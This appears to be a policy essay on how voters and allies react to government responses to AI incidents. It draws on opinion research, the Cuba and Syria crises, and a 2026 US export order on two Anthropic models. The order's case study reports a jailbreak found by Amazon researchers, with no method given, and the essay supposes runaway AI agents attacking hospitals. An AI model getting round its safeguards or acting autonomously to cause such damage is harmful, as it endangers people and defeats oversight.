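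These experiments mostly assume that somebody meant to attack. A runaway agent may do the same damage without anyone ordering it. Since anger usually depends on blame, voters might be angry at a careless developer and demand a prosecution, but see little reason to retaliate against its home country. They might also blame their own government for leaving the hospital's network exposed. Both are guesses, because nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests whether voters want their leader to respond differently to deliberate and accidental AI attacks.

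### What polls can tell about foreign AI

People tell pollsters that they want rules for AI, but the questions are usually about rules in general. In a Gallup survey in the spring of 2025, 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Respondents did not have to choose between their security and a foreign product they liked, or accept the risk of retaliation.

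TikTok offers a better test of how people feel about losing a popular service. Pew Research Center found that support for banning the Chinese-owned video app fell from 50 per cent of American adults in March 2023 to 34 per cent in early 2025. Support was much lower among TikTok users. Donald Trump had tried to ban the app in his first term, but after returning to office in January 2025 he delayed enforcing a law that would have banned it. The polls do not prove that public opinion changed his mind.

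Restrictions can be popular if most voters do not have to give anything up. In a YouGov poll in November 2024, 77 per cent of Australians supported the government's plan to ban under-16s from social media, even though the ban mostly affected American companies. The respondents were adults, who would keep their own accounts, and the government had presented the ban as a way to protect children. Similarly, requiring Grok to stop making sexualised images of real people would take little from most of its users, while blocking X would take away a service that many people used for other things.

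These comparisons have limits. Losing an AI model might hurt people more than losing a video app, which is mainly entertainment, if they have come to depend on the model for their work. It might hurt less if they can switch to a rival chatbot in minutes. No public experiment seems to vary only whether a banned chatbot is Chinese or American, so the evidence cannot show how much more harshly voters would treat a rival's company than an ally's.

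Evidence on force against AI projects is even more indirect, because nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether voters would support bombing a foreign data centre to prevent dangerous AI development. In the closest well-known study, *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, Tomz and Weeks (2013) asked people in Britain and the United States about attacking a country that was about to build its first nuclear bomb. In both countries, support was more than 10 percentage points lower if the target was a democracy. Voters would probably resist an attack on a friendly democracy's AI laboratory at least as strongly, since the danger from an unfinished AI model is harder to show than that from a bomb.

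### What people object to

A government may face quite different complaints about the same intervention, so a single approval figure can hide the reason for its unpopularity.

Casualties can affect elections long after a war begins. In *Battlefield Casualties and Ballot-Box Defeat*, Kriner and Shen (2020) found that American states and counties that had lost more of their people in Iraq and Afghanistan tended to support Donald Trump more in 2016. Some of these places had turned away from the Republicans in the mid-2000s. Trump promised both a stronger military and fewer "stupid wars", so these voters may have wanted strength without more fighting. The finding compares places, so it does not establish how individual bereaved families voted. If an AI dispute led to a war, the public might eventually care more about the deaths than about the incident that started it.

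Higher prices and lost exports are a more likely problem in a dispute with a large trading partner. Blanchard, Bown and Chor found in *Did Trump's Trade War Impact the 2018 Election?* that Republican candidates lost support in counties hit by other countries' retaliatory tariffs, and gained no clear benefit in places that American tariffs protected. A government that banned an American chatbot might therefore lose votes among exporters if the United States responded with tariffs.

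Voters can object to an action because they fear escalation, even if nobody has yet died in a counterattack. In the fictional North Korean crisis, a president who had made a vague threat lost more support by using nuclear weapons than by responding without them. This is an extreme case, and people may not feel the same way about disabling a server. But it shows that a leader can lose more support by carrying out a threat than by dropping it.

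Voters may also suspect that a leader is acting for party-political reasons. Evers and colleagues found that Republicans and Democrats punished an empty threat about equally, so people did not simply excuse their own side. But Trager and Vavreck measured approval for every way a crisis could end, including war, and found that approval depended strongly on what the parties said about the crisis. A government that briefs the opposition early may therefore do better than one that surprises it.

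### Which responses are likely to be unpopular?

The table gives a judgement for each response, including threats and inaction, assuming a democracy is responding to a serious but not catastrophic incident. "Evidence" refers to the effect on voters, not whether the measure works.

| Response | Likeliest complaint at home | Likely political cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private complaint | The government was too soft or kept it secret | Low, unless voters later learn of serious harm | Weak; a few recent cases |
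| Public warning | The warning came late or caused needless alarm | Low | Weak |
| Ban on official devices | Inconvenience for staff and contractors | Low | Weak; few voters lose anything |
| Fine or prosecution | Harm to free speech or investment | Low to moderate | Weak; polls favour AI rules in general |
| Blocking a popular service | People lose something they use | Moderate, and higher if there is no substitute | Moderate for apps; none found for chatbots |
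| Sanctions or export controls | Higher prices, lost sales, retaliation | Moderate, and concentrated in some areas | Moderate, from trade disputes |
| Cyber disruption | It might provoke a wider conflict | Low to moderate if nobody dies | Weak |
| Armed force | Deaths and fear of war | High, but lower after a deadly attack | Moderate in general; untested for AI |
| Clear public threat, then retreat | The leader broke her word or was incompetent | Moderate | Strong in surveys; disputed in history |
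| Doing nothing | The government failed to protect people | Low for minor harm, perhaps high after deaths | Weak and mostly indirect |

Even the better evidence does not measure how many votes a leader would lose. Participants in an experiment read about one crisis and immediately judge one fictional leader. Real voters may hear about the crisis from a party they already support, and by the next election they may care more about wages or hospitals. A 16-point difference in disapproval could therefore become a much smaller difference in votes, or none. Leaders who believe that voters will punish them may still rule out an option before the public has heard of it.

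A leader has more control over her first statement than over most of these reactions. If she publicly threatens a severe response before she knows who is responsible, she may offend doves immediately and hawks later if she backs down.

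## Do allies lose trust when a state stands aside, or when it acts?

Allies can lose trust in a government whether it acts or stands aside. They are likely to resent inaction most when they needed help and had good reason to expect it, and action most when it endangers or harms them without warning. Researchers disagree about whether allies also judge a government by how it treated others. Nearly all the evidence on that question comes from wars and military crises, but in June 2026 an American order about two AI models gave allied governments a sudden reason to doubt Washington.

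### Why it is hard to reassure an ally

Glenn Snyder thought that easing the fear of abandonment tends to increase the fear of entrapment. Suppose a small country believes that a hostile neighbour is using AI to break into its power stations, and asks a powerful ally for a firm promise of help. If the ally gives the promise, the small country has less reason to fear facing the neighbour alone, but also less reason to be careful. It may threaten the neighbour or attack its networks, possibly drawing the ally into a fight it would otherwise have avoided. If the ally stays vague, it can restrain the small country more easily, but the small country may start looking for other allies.

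Which fear is stronger depends largely on how much each partner needs the other. Before the First World War, Germany had few friends apart from Austria-Hungary, which is one reason it backed Austria-Hungary against Serbia in 1914 despite the danger. Snyder thought the problem was milder for the superpowers during the Cold War, because each had too much at stake in Europe to desert its allies there, so those allies had less reason to fear abandonment.

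The hostile neighbour also hears the promise. A firm promise may deter it, or may convince it that the two allies are preparing to attack. A government that wants to reassure its ally therefore has to consider how both the ally and the neighbour will behave afterwards.

### Does past inaction count against a government?

Leaders often argue that they must act in one dispute to keep the trust of allies elsewhere, as American supporters of striking Syria did in 2013. The argument works only if other governments judge a state's character by what it did in a different dispute.

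Jonathan Mercer doubted that allies usually lose trust in either case. Drawing on psychological research, he argued in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) that people tend to attribute conduct they dislike to character, and conduct they like to circumstances. If an ally helps, its partner thinks that it had little choice or was serving its own interests. If the ally refuses, the partner may decide that it is unreliable. Mercer studied how decision-makers explained other governments' actions in three crises before the First World War, over Morocco in 1905–06, Bosnia in 1908–09 and Morocco again in 1911. He concluded that a reputation is not worth fighting for, partly because a government cannot control how others will explain its conduct.

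His theory is less reassuring to a government that stands aside than his conclusion suggests. It implies that an ally will give a country little credit for helping but may hold a refusal against it. It also implies that the ally will do so only if it dislikes the refusal, so a partner that never wanted an intervention has no reason to see inaction as a character flaw.

Daryl Press reached a similar conclusion in *Calculating Credibility* (2005). He asked whether leaders believe a threat because of the past behaviour of the country making it, or because of its current military power and the interests it has at stake. He tested both explanations against records of private discussions. His cases were Germany's view of Britain and France before the Second World War, and the crises over Berlin and Cuba between 1958 and 1962. Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines over West Berlin and let them pass.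 If past behaviour mattered most, American and British officials should have taken each new threat less seriously. Press found that they did not, and that their assessments followed the growth of Soviet power.

The German case fits Press's argument less well. Before invading Poland in 1939, Hitler told his generals that his opponents were little worms and that he had seen them at Munich, where they had given way the year before. Press argues that German assessments of Britain and France nevertheless rested mainly on the two countries' military weakness.

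In *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo used statistics to study militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. They found that a country that had backed down in an earlier dispute was more likely to face a new challenge, allowing for other influences such as military power. The effect also appeared in disputes unlike the earlier one.

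The two sides could both be partly right because they measure different things. Press studied what leaders said during crises, when they had fresh information about troops and interests. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo studied how often disputes began. A rival that expects a country to give way may challenge it more often. By the time the challenge becomes a crisis, that expectation has already affected the rival's decision, and officials may talk mostly about military forces.

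Past conduct can also show what a state cares about. Suppose a government does nothing while a foreign AI system disrupts hospitals in a neighbouring country. Its allies might conclude that it does not consider such attacks its concern, without thinking it timid. Press would call that a judgement about interests, even though the allies based it on past behaviour.

An experiment by Joshua Kertzer, Jonathan Renshon and Yarhi-Milo supports this mixed view. In *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (2021), members of the American public judged how determined fictional countries would be in a dispute. The researchers varied many features of the countries at once, and participants paid attention to military capabilities, the stakes and past actions.

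Most of this research is about whether rivals believe threats, not whether allies trust promises. Douglas Gibler's *The Costs of Reneging* (2008) came closer to the second question. It found that a leader's record of honouring or breaking alliance commitments affected the chances of forming new alliances. This suggests that an ally has much more reason to worry about a government that breaks a promise to help than about one that stays out of a dispute it never promised to join.

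### The islands that allies did not want defended

In *What Allies Want* (2020), Iain Henry questions whether allies want a powerful partner to stand by every ally. He distinguishes loyalty, which means supporting an ally whatever the dispute, from reliability, which each ally judges by how likely the partner is to desert it or drag it into a war.

His main case is the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55. In September 1954 the Chinese Communists began shelling Quemoy, a small island just off the mainland. Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government on Taiwan held Quemoy and wanted American help to keep it and the other islands along the coast. The usual argument about credibility implies that the United States had to help, or its other allies would doubt that it would defend them.

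Britain, Australia and New Zealand were among those allies, but they pressed the United States to limit its support for Chiang. They feared that the Americans would start a war with China, possibly a nuclear one, over islands that mattered little to them.

President Eisenhower's government partly limited its commitment to defend the Chinese Nationalists. In December 1954 it signed a defence treaty with them that covered Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores but made no firm commitment to the islands along the coast. In an accompanying exchange of notes, the Nationalists agreed to use force only with American consent, except in an emergency amounting to self-defence. When the Communists threatened the Dachen islands early in 1955, the US Navy helped to evacuate them. Washington also tried to persuade Chiang to give up or thin out the garrisons on Quemoy and Matsu, but he refused. The crisis eased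 in April after China offered to talk.

Chiang had good reason to feel let down. Henry argues that other allies watching did not share his disappointment, because they would have seen complete American loyalty to him as a danger to themselves. American restraint could therefore make the United States look less reliable to Taipei but more reliable to Canberra.

This is a single crisis, and Henry's argument works best when the watching allies fear entrapment. An ally that expected to be China's next target could have concluded from the evacuation of the Dachens that the United States might abandon it too. A government would therefore need to ask each ally what it wants before deciding that credibility requires action against a foreign AI system. An ally that has suffered a similar attack may want a forceful response, while one that hosts American cyber units may worry about being hit in retaliation.

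### After the withdrawal from Afghanistan

The American withdrawal from Afghanistan in August 2021 revived the dispute about reputation. The government that the United States had supported for almost 20 years collapsed before the last American troops left, and critics predicted that allies from Europe to Taiwan would lose faith in American promises. Others replied that leaving a long and costly war was weak evidence of whether the United States would defend a treaty ally.

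D. G. Kim, Joshua Byun and Jiyoung Ko argue in *Remember Kabul?* (2024) that the effect of the withdrawal from Afghanistan on American credibility depends on the strategic context in which people see it. An ally in East Asia might take it as a sign that the United States abandons its partners, or might be reassured if it believed the withdrawal freed American forces to deal with China. This fits Henry's argument, since people are asking what the decision means for their own country.

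Experiments cannot directly measure how the US withdrawal from Afghanistan affected allies' trust, because there is no comparison group for whom the United States stayed. Researchers can only remind people of the withdrawal, or describe it in different ways, and compare the answers. Participants who watched the fall of Kabul on television may have changed their minds long before the survey, so a small difference between the groups would not prove that the withdrawal itself did little damage.

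People in allied countries seem to have judged the decision to withdraw from Afghanistan separately from how it was carried out. In a Pew Research Center survey in the spring of 2022, covering mostly American allies, about half of people in the typical country thought the withdrawal was the right decision, but more than half thought the United States had handled it badly. Around four in five still considered the United States a reliable partner. But Russia invaded Ukraine shortly before or during most of the interviews, and American help for Ukraine may have restored confidence that the withdrawal had damaged.

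### The American order on two Anthropic models

Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The company at first gave access only to selected organisations, so they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. On 9 June 2026 it publicly released Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards. Three days later the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5.

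| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells the US Treasury secretary about a way round Fable's safeguards. |
| 12 June | The order reaches Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. Both models are offline worldwide by 10 p.m. |
| 14–17 June | Canadian and European leaders respond, partly at the G7 summit in France. |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department lets "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5. |
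| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls on both models. |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access. |

The government cited national security. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details, but that the company understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers had found the jailbreak while testing Fable. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen uncovered only a few minor, already known weaknesses, which other public models could also find. A second reason may have been a suspicion, reported in Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, that someone who should not have had access to Mythos had obtained it.

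The order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to the models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans.

The order's legal basis made it harder for allies to accept. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order rested partly on a rule meant to keep technology from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. But the order applied to every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. A Canadian hospital needed the same licence as a Chinese intelligence agency, though officials would presumably have treated the two applications differently.

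### Who knew beforehand

Herrera and Nolan report that the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models.

Other parts of the US government had no guaranteed say either. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a congressional committee in July that the order had not gone through a review by other departments, according to S&P Global (2026). He said this kind of letter did not require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but a letter that creates a new licence requirement does not need their approval. Commerce could therefore make a decision that affected every ally without consulting the officials who manage relations with them.

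European governments seem to have had no useful warning. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI takes centre stage at G7*, writes that the cutoff left them and other Western allies "flat-footed". The evidence on Canada is less clear. Erkul Dayanc (2026), in *Canadian premier warns AI export ban shows risks of reliance*, reports that Prime Minister Mark Carney said there was still "a good flow of information" with American officials and that Washington had raised concerns about the models' risks. His remarks don't show whether Canada knew about the order before Anthropic carried it out, or whether it had a chance to influence the American response.

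### Reactions in Canada and Europe

Carney did not accuse the United States of breaking Canada's trust. "Nobody has done anything wrong," he said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Canada's Mark Carney says U.S. AI restrictions underscore risks of dependence* (2026). He thought the mistake would be to keep relying on so few suppliers. The criticism was mild but could have serious consequences, since a country can reduce its dependence on an ally while staying on good terms with it.

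The European Commission accepted that powerful models might need controls but objected to discrimination against partners. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told Bertuzzi it would be hard to find a more trusted partner than Europe. The timing was bad because Brussels was preparing to join Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains.

Newsday (2026) reports that French president Emmanuel Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of advanced models, but described their response as "strictly nationalist". He said France would put more money into its own AI industry in case international cooperation failed. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes a stronger warning from Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, that a country dependent on others for technology can be "unplugged overnight".

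Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, was gentler. She praised American efforts to make AI companies act responsibly and argued that both sides would gain if Europe could use the best models, according to Stargardter in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. The G7 leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. The allies' requests for more American technology suggest that they had not given up on the United States.

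Most of these leaders objected to how Washington had acted, but did not ask it to ignore the risk. Just Security points out that many allied governments were already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. The measure was meant to stop attackers, but it also took the tool away from defenders for about two and a half weeks.

### How Washington defended the order

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that it acted reluctantly after Amodei refused (Fortune, 2026). Senior officials called the controls a last resort. Kessler denied that the decision was based on a phone call from Jassy and said that the government made its own assessments of advanced models.

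The White House also presented the decision as protection for allies. In Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, a spokesman said the administration was addressing security concerns that affected both the United States and its partners. Attackers using Fable could have broken into European banks as easily as American ones.

An urgent danger is a fair reason to give a company very little time, but a weaker reason for not telling allies, since a call to Ottawa or Brussels would not have delayed the letter. It also does not explain why the order had to distinguish between Americans and foreigners, since American criminals can use jailbreaks too.

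### How access came back

Access returned in stages, first to American organisations. The letter of 26 June let selected partners and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, and Anthropic said the partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, according to Mayer Brown. Controls on Fable remained in place. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* explains that by the time Fable returned on 1 July, Anthropic had added more filters to block attempts to get round its safeguards.

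The European Union's cybersecurity agency had to wait longer. MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reports that the Commission said on 1 July that Anthropic's invitation to use Mythos had not yet led to access. The agency later received access for defensive purposes only. The order was not the only cause of the delay, because the talks had begun in late May and Techzine describes months of argument over the terms.

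Allies still had reason for concern after the controls ended. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, as Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) notes. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models. Allies also knew that the bureau had these tools.

### How much trust the order cost

Nobody has measured how much trust allies lost, and some of the distrust predated the order. Ten months before it, *Washington's Quest for AI Dominance* (Scott, 2025) described allies who wanted alternatives to American technology. Earlier in June, the EU had also announced its plan for "tech sovereignty", meaning less dependence on foreign suppliers. Leaders who had long wanted to spend more on European AI could use the episode to argue for it.

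It is also hard to tell from allies' later behaviour whether they have lost trust. The European Commission kept seeking access to Mythos after the controls ended, but perhaps because it needed the tool rather than because it had forgiven Washington. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Axios in June that no other country was close enough to the United States in data centres or chip production to worry the administration. An ally may therefore lose trust but keep cooperating for years while it slowly spends money on becoming less dependent on the United States.

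Cameron Kerry was acting US commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the extent of American surveillance. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (2026), he recalls how President Obama tried to calm Americans by saying that one programme did not apply to US citizens. People everywhere else took this as confirmation that it applied to them. A rule based on American nationality had much the same effect in 2026.

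The Obama administration then declassified documents, appointed independent experts and added safeguards for foreigners. Kerry thinks distrust lasted anyway, and the EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending Europeans' data to the United States. The comparison is limited because the surveillance was secret and went on for years, while the order on Anthropic was public and ended in 18 days. But it suggests that distrust can still affect laws and purchasing decisions after leaders have stopped complaining.

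### A test of action only

In June 2026 the United States restricted a developer on its own territory, so the order was not an intervention against a foreign AI deployment. For Canada and Europe, the order came from a foreign government. The case shows how allies react to abrupt action that affects them, but it gives very little evidence of how they react to inaction.

The complaints at the G7 summit cannot show that restraint would have been better for the alliance, because no one knows what would have happened if Washington had left Fable alone. Criminals might have used the jailbreak to attack a French bank, and French ministers might then have asked why the Americans had ignored a warning from Amazon. Or nothing might have happened, and no ally would have noticed the decision.

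### When to expect a loss of trust

A state is most likely to lose an ally's trust by standing aside when the ally is the victim, has asked for help and has a promise that seems to cover the case. Gibler's findings on broken commitments support this more directly than the research on threats does. The loss should be larger if helping would have been easy. For example, if a foreign AI system is attacking an ally's hospitals from servers on a government's own territory, that government could order the servers' owner to disconnect them. If it does not, the ally will struggle to find an innocent explanation.

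Standing aside should damage trust much less when the watching allies fear escalation, as Britain and Australia did in 1954–55, or when nobody yet knows who is responsible. A government can limit the damage further by offering something other than force, such as forensic help or a warning to other likely victims. The refusal may still hurt the country that asked for help, while other allies are more likely to wonder whether they would also be refused in a dispute that mattered to them.

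Acting without consulting allies is likely to damage their trust most when they suffer part of the harm, have no chance to prepare and cannot easily replace what they lose. The June order met all three conditions to some degree. It also put allies in the same legal category as rivals, which turned an argument about safety into one about whether the United States regarded them as partners. The same reasoning would apply to a cyber disruption that knocked out an ally's servers or a strike launched from an ally's base.

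In a real emergency, an ally may accept that there was no time to ask for its opinion, but it will seldom accept learning of the decision only after its hospitals and banks feel the effects. A measure is also easier to accept if it is narrow, has an end date and comes with a quick way to apply for exceptions. Governments can agree beforehand on whom to call and which allied organisations will keep access, even without knowing what the next dangerous model will do.

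## How did leaders weigh voters and allies in past crises?

In three well-documented crises, American presidents worried about both voters and allies and tried to avoid choosing between them. In 1962 John F. Kennedy ended the confrontation over Soviet missiles in Cuba with a concession that he hid from voters and allies. In 2013 Barack Obama asked Congress to share responsibility for bombing Syria. In 2016 his government waited until after the presidential election to punish Russia for interfering in it.

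### Cuba in 1962: an air strike or a blockade

Kennedy learned on the morning of 16 October 1962 that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. A spy plane had photographed the sites two days earlier. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume XI*, Secretary of State Dean Rusk suggested two options when Kennedy met his main advisers before noon. The United States could bomb the sites quickly and alone, or first warn its allies and Moscow that the missiles might lead to war. Within days the group was also considering an invasion and a naval blockade.

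An air strike might destroy the missiles before they were ready to fire. But the air force could not promise to hit them all, the bombs would kill Soviet soldiers, and Khrushchev might respond by seizing West Berlin. A strike would also work best as a surprise, which made it hard to consult the allies who might suffer the retaliation. A blockade was less violent and gave Khrushchev time to reconsider. It would stop more missiles from arriving but would not remove those already on the island.

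Kennedy secretly taped many of his meetings during the Cuban missile crisis. On 18 October 1962 he said that the allies saw Cuba as an American fixation and thought the United States slightly demented about it. The next day he told his generals that if attacking Cuba led to the loss of Berlin, Europeans would blame trigger-happy Americans.

President Kennedy also had to consider what he had already told American voters. His brother Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, recalled suggesting on 4 September that the president state unequivocally that the United States would not tolerate offensive missiles in Cuba. The president issued a public warning that day. Republicans were accusing him of ignoring a Soviet military build-up, and congressional elections were two months away. Theodore Sorensen, his speechwriter, later said that the president had drawn a line he thought the Soviets would not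 cross. On the tape of 16 October, the president wished he had said in September that he did not care about the missiles. Because he had said the opposite, he thought that doing nothing would increase the danger.

Kennedy chose the blockade and announced it on television on 22 October. Two hours earlier he had told the leaders of Congress, and two senior senators from his own party, Richard Russell and William Fulbright, had urged him to invade instead. The allies had no more influence on the plan. In Paris, the French president, Charles de Gaulle, asked Kennedy's envoy whether he had come to consult or to inform. The envoy admitted he had come to inform, and de Gaulle supported Kennedy anyway.

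An intelligence note of 25 October, reprinted in the State Department's *Cuban Missile Crisis and Aftermath*, reported that Soviet ships were still turning back from the blockade, but that Moscow was trying to get it lifted while keeping the missiles in Cuba.

### The secret trade over Turkey

The United States had its own nuclear missiles near the Soviet Union, the obsolete and vulnerable Jupiters in Turkey and Italy. Early in the crisis, Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, advised Kennedy to treat missile bases anywhere as negotiable, according to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60*. On 27 October Khrushchev publicly demanded that the United States remove the Jupiters from Turkey in return for his removing the Soviet missiles from Cuba.

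The idea of trading away the Jupiter missiles in Turkey divided Kennedy's advisers, partly because it might damage the alliance. Burr and Nuti's *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis* describes a telegram from Raymond Hare, the ambassador in Ankara, who saw a good case for a trade but warned that Washington would lose much if the Turks thought it was giving up their interests "to appease an enemy". Vice President Lyndon Johnson feared that Turkey would no longer expect the United States to defend it.

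Kennedy thought the allies might be angrier about a war than about trading the American missiles in Turkey for the Soviet missiles in Cuba. On the tape of 27 October 1962, he said that any rational person would think the trade fair, and that the NATO countries would lose their courage once blood began to flow. If he bombed Cuba to avoid giving up some obsolete missiles, and the Soviet Union then attacked Turkey or Berlin, the allies would ask why he had refused the trade. Although Turkey had reason to fear that the United States would abandon it, other allies had more reason to fear being drawn into a war.

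That evening Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Kennedy promised that the Jupiters would leave Turkey within four or five months, as long as Moscow kept the arrangement secret. Only nine American officials knew about the deal. The next day Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw his missiles, and the public heard about only one American concession, a promise not to invade Cuba.

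The trade was not Khrushchev's only reason for withdrawing the missiles. According to the National Security Archive, he told the Czechoslovak leader two days later that Moscow had needed to act very quickly because of the threat of invasion. Bernstein, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, calls the American offer a "hedged promise" and notes that the documents available to him do not establish what Kennedy would have done if Khrushchev had refused. Rusk later disclosed a further plan, never used, for the UN secretary-general to propose the trade publicly so that Kennedy could accept it. Kennedy may therefore have been willing to make the trade openly.

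### What secrecy did for Kennedy

On 29 October Dobrynin delivered a letter in which Khrushchev confirmed the deal. Robert Kennedy returned it the next day. By Dobrynin's account, quoted in the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022), Kennedy said that such a document could cause "irreparable harm to my political career" if it ever came out. Kennedy wrote in a *Memorandum for The Secretary of State* (1962) about the same meeting that he had told Dobrynin there could never be any deal over the Turkish bases. Rusk was one of the nine who knew about the deal, so the memo was more likely to mislead later readers than to mislead him.

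In calls he taped on 28 October, Kennedy gave three former presidents a false account of the settlement. He told Harry Truman that "we rejected that", meaning the Turkish trade. He then helped two friendly journalists with a magazine article that criticised Stevenson for favouring the kind of bargain Kennedy had made. The article accused Stevenson of wanting "a Munich", a reference to the 1938 agreement in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. According to the historian Gregg Herken, Kennedy had pencilled in the line himself.

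Kennedy's approval rating rose by about a dozen points in Gallup's polls, and his party did fairly well in the November elections. But voters knew only half of the settlement. Nobody can say how they would have reacted to the rest, though both Kennedys clearly expected it to hurt them.

Secrecy did less to protect the alliance, because Washington still had to persuade Turkey and Italy to give up the Jupiter missiles. In December the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told his Turkish counterpart, İlhami Sancar, that submarines carrying Polaris missiles would protect Turkey better. Sancar replied that removing the Jupiters would damage confidence in the United States and leave Turkey feeling alone. Turkey asked for Turkish crews on the submarines, but Washington refused. It offered to deliver fighter-bombers earlier, reversed planned cuts in military aid, and sent a Polaris submarine to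 the port of Izmir in April 1963, according to the National Security Archive (2023). The last Jupiter in Turkey came down on 24 April.

Some allies guessed what had happened. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, found in January 1963 that almost everyone he spoke to in Rome suspected a missile deal. Italy's prime minister asked Kennedy and McNamara about it, and both denied it. In 1970 a former Turkish leader, İsmet İnönü, told his parliament that Turkey had learned of the deal. By then Turkey had quarrelled openly with Washington over Cyprus, so it is hard to say how much the deal itself damaged trust.

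Khrushchev also had an ally to consider. He agreed to withdraw Soviet missiles from Cuba without consulting Fidel Castro, who was furious.

### Syria in 2013: a warning and a sarin attack

In answer to a reporter's question on 20 August 2012, Obama said that moving or using "a whole bunch" of Syria's chemical weapons would cross a red line and change his calculations. He did not say what he would do, and he did not use force when reports of small chemical attacks followed. On 21 August 2013, the forces of Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, fired rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin into Ghouta, a group of Damascus suburbs. The US government estimated that the attack killed more than 1,400 people, although some other counts were much lower.

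Obama could order a limited missile strike at once, seek more support first, or look for a diplomatic solution. He did not want a long campaign to overthrow Assad. Russia would have vetoed any UN authorisation, so a strike had no clear legal basis. Britain was expected to take part, but on 29 August the House of Commons defeated the government by 285 votes to 272. The motion had promised a second vote before any British attack, so MPs refused to approve force even in principle. Many remembered the faulty intelligence that had helped take Britain into Iraq in 2003. The prime minister, David Cameron, said he would respect the vote.

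American forces were ready by the next day. That night Obama told his aides he wanted Congress to approve the strike first, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why Obama switched direction on Syria*. If Congress agreed, it would share the blame for anything that went wrong, and if it refused, he could say that lawmakers had stopped him.

Andrew Bacevich, a historian and retired colonel, said in Frontline's *The President Blinked* that Obama asked Congress to vote because he was looking for a way to avoid carrying out his threat. A September 2013 commentary from the Carnegie Endowment suggested that he probably asked Congress because he lacked foreign support, since he had bombed Libya without a vote there when he had a coalition. Obama said that the country would be stronger if its representatives agreed. He could have had all of these motives, and an ally's parliament had just shown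 him that such a vote was possible.

Another commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2013) warned that the delay from going to Congress could give Assad two or three more weeks to move his forces, and that a "no" vote would make it very hard to act afterwards.

Public opinion moved against Obama during the debate. At the start of September, Pew Research Center found that 48 per cent of Americans opposed air strikes and 29 per cent supported them. A week later, 63 per cent opposed them. About eight in ten people in a CNN poll thought that Assad's government had used chemical weapons, but most did not want Congress to authorise an attack, so better proof would probably not have changed many minds.

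Allies disagreed with one another. The New Statesman observed at the time that France was the only Western government eager to attack. French aircraft were ready when Obama changed course, but the French president, François Hollande, would not strike without the Americans and soon wanted to wait for the UN inspectors' report as well. The Arab League did not endorse an American attack, but Saudi Arabia and some other Gulf states wanted one. In October Saudi Arabia turned down a seat on the UN Security Council, partly in protest over Syria. A strike would have pleased the French and Saudi governments but gone against the British parliament and most American voters.

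On 9 September the US secretary of state, John Kerry, remarked that Assad could avoid an attack by giving up all his chemical weapons. Russia took up the idea within hours. Obama asked Congress to postpone its vote, which he would probably have lost, and on 14 September the two powers agreed on a plan. By June 2014 Syria had handed over the last of the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it had declared.

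### Did the decision damage American credibility?

Critics argue that Obama taught Assad and other leaders that they could ignore American threats. The New Arab's *Obama on the wrong side of the red line* calls his decision not to strike Assad a catastrophic retreat. The Washington Institute's *Red Line Revisited* mentions that Philip Gordon, Obama's former Middle East adviser, believed that the United States should have struck. It also argues that sparing Assad did not stop him killing civilians or lead Russia to cooperate more widely. Russia sent forces to help him in 2015. French officials later suggested that Obama's restraint had encouraged Russia to seize Crimea in 2014.

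Obama said he was "very proud" of the decision. His officials argued that the threat of force had made the agreement possible, and the agreement removed far more chemicals than a limited strike could have destroyed. Bombing the stores could also have released the poison. Responsible Statecraft (2023) adds that an attack without UN authorisation would have been illegal, and that supporters of a strike were putting American credibility above the UN Charter.

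Syria did not declare its entire chemical weapons program under the agreement. In April 2017 its air force dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun and killed more than 80 people. Three days later, President Trump fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase. He attacked again a year later, with Britain and France, in response to another chemical attack. Neither the agreement nor the first limited strike had stopped Assad from using chemical weapons.

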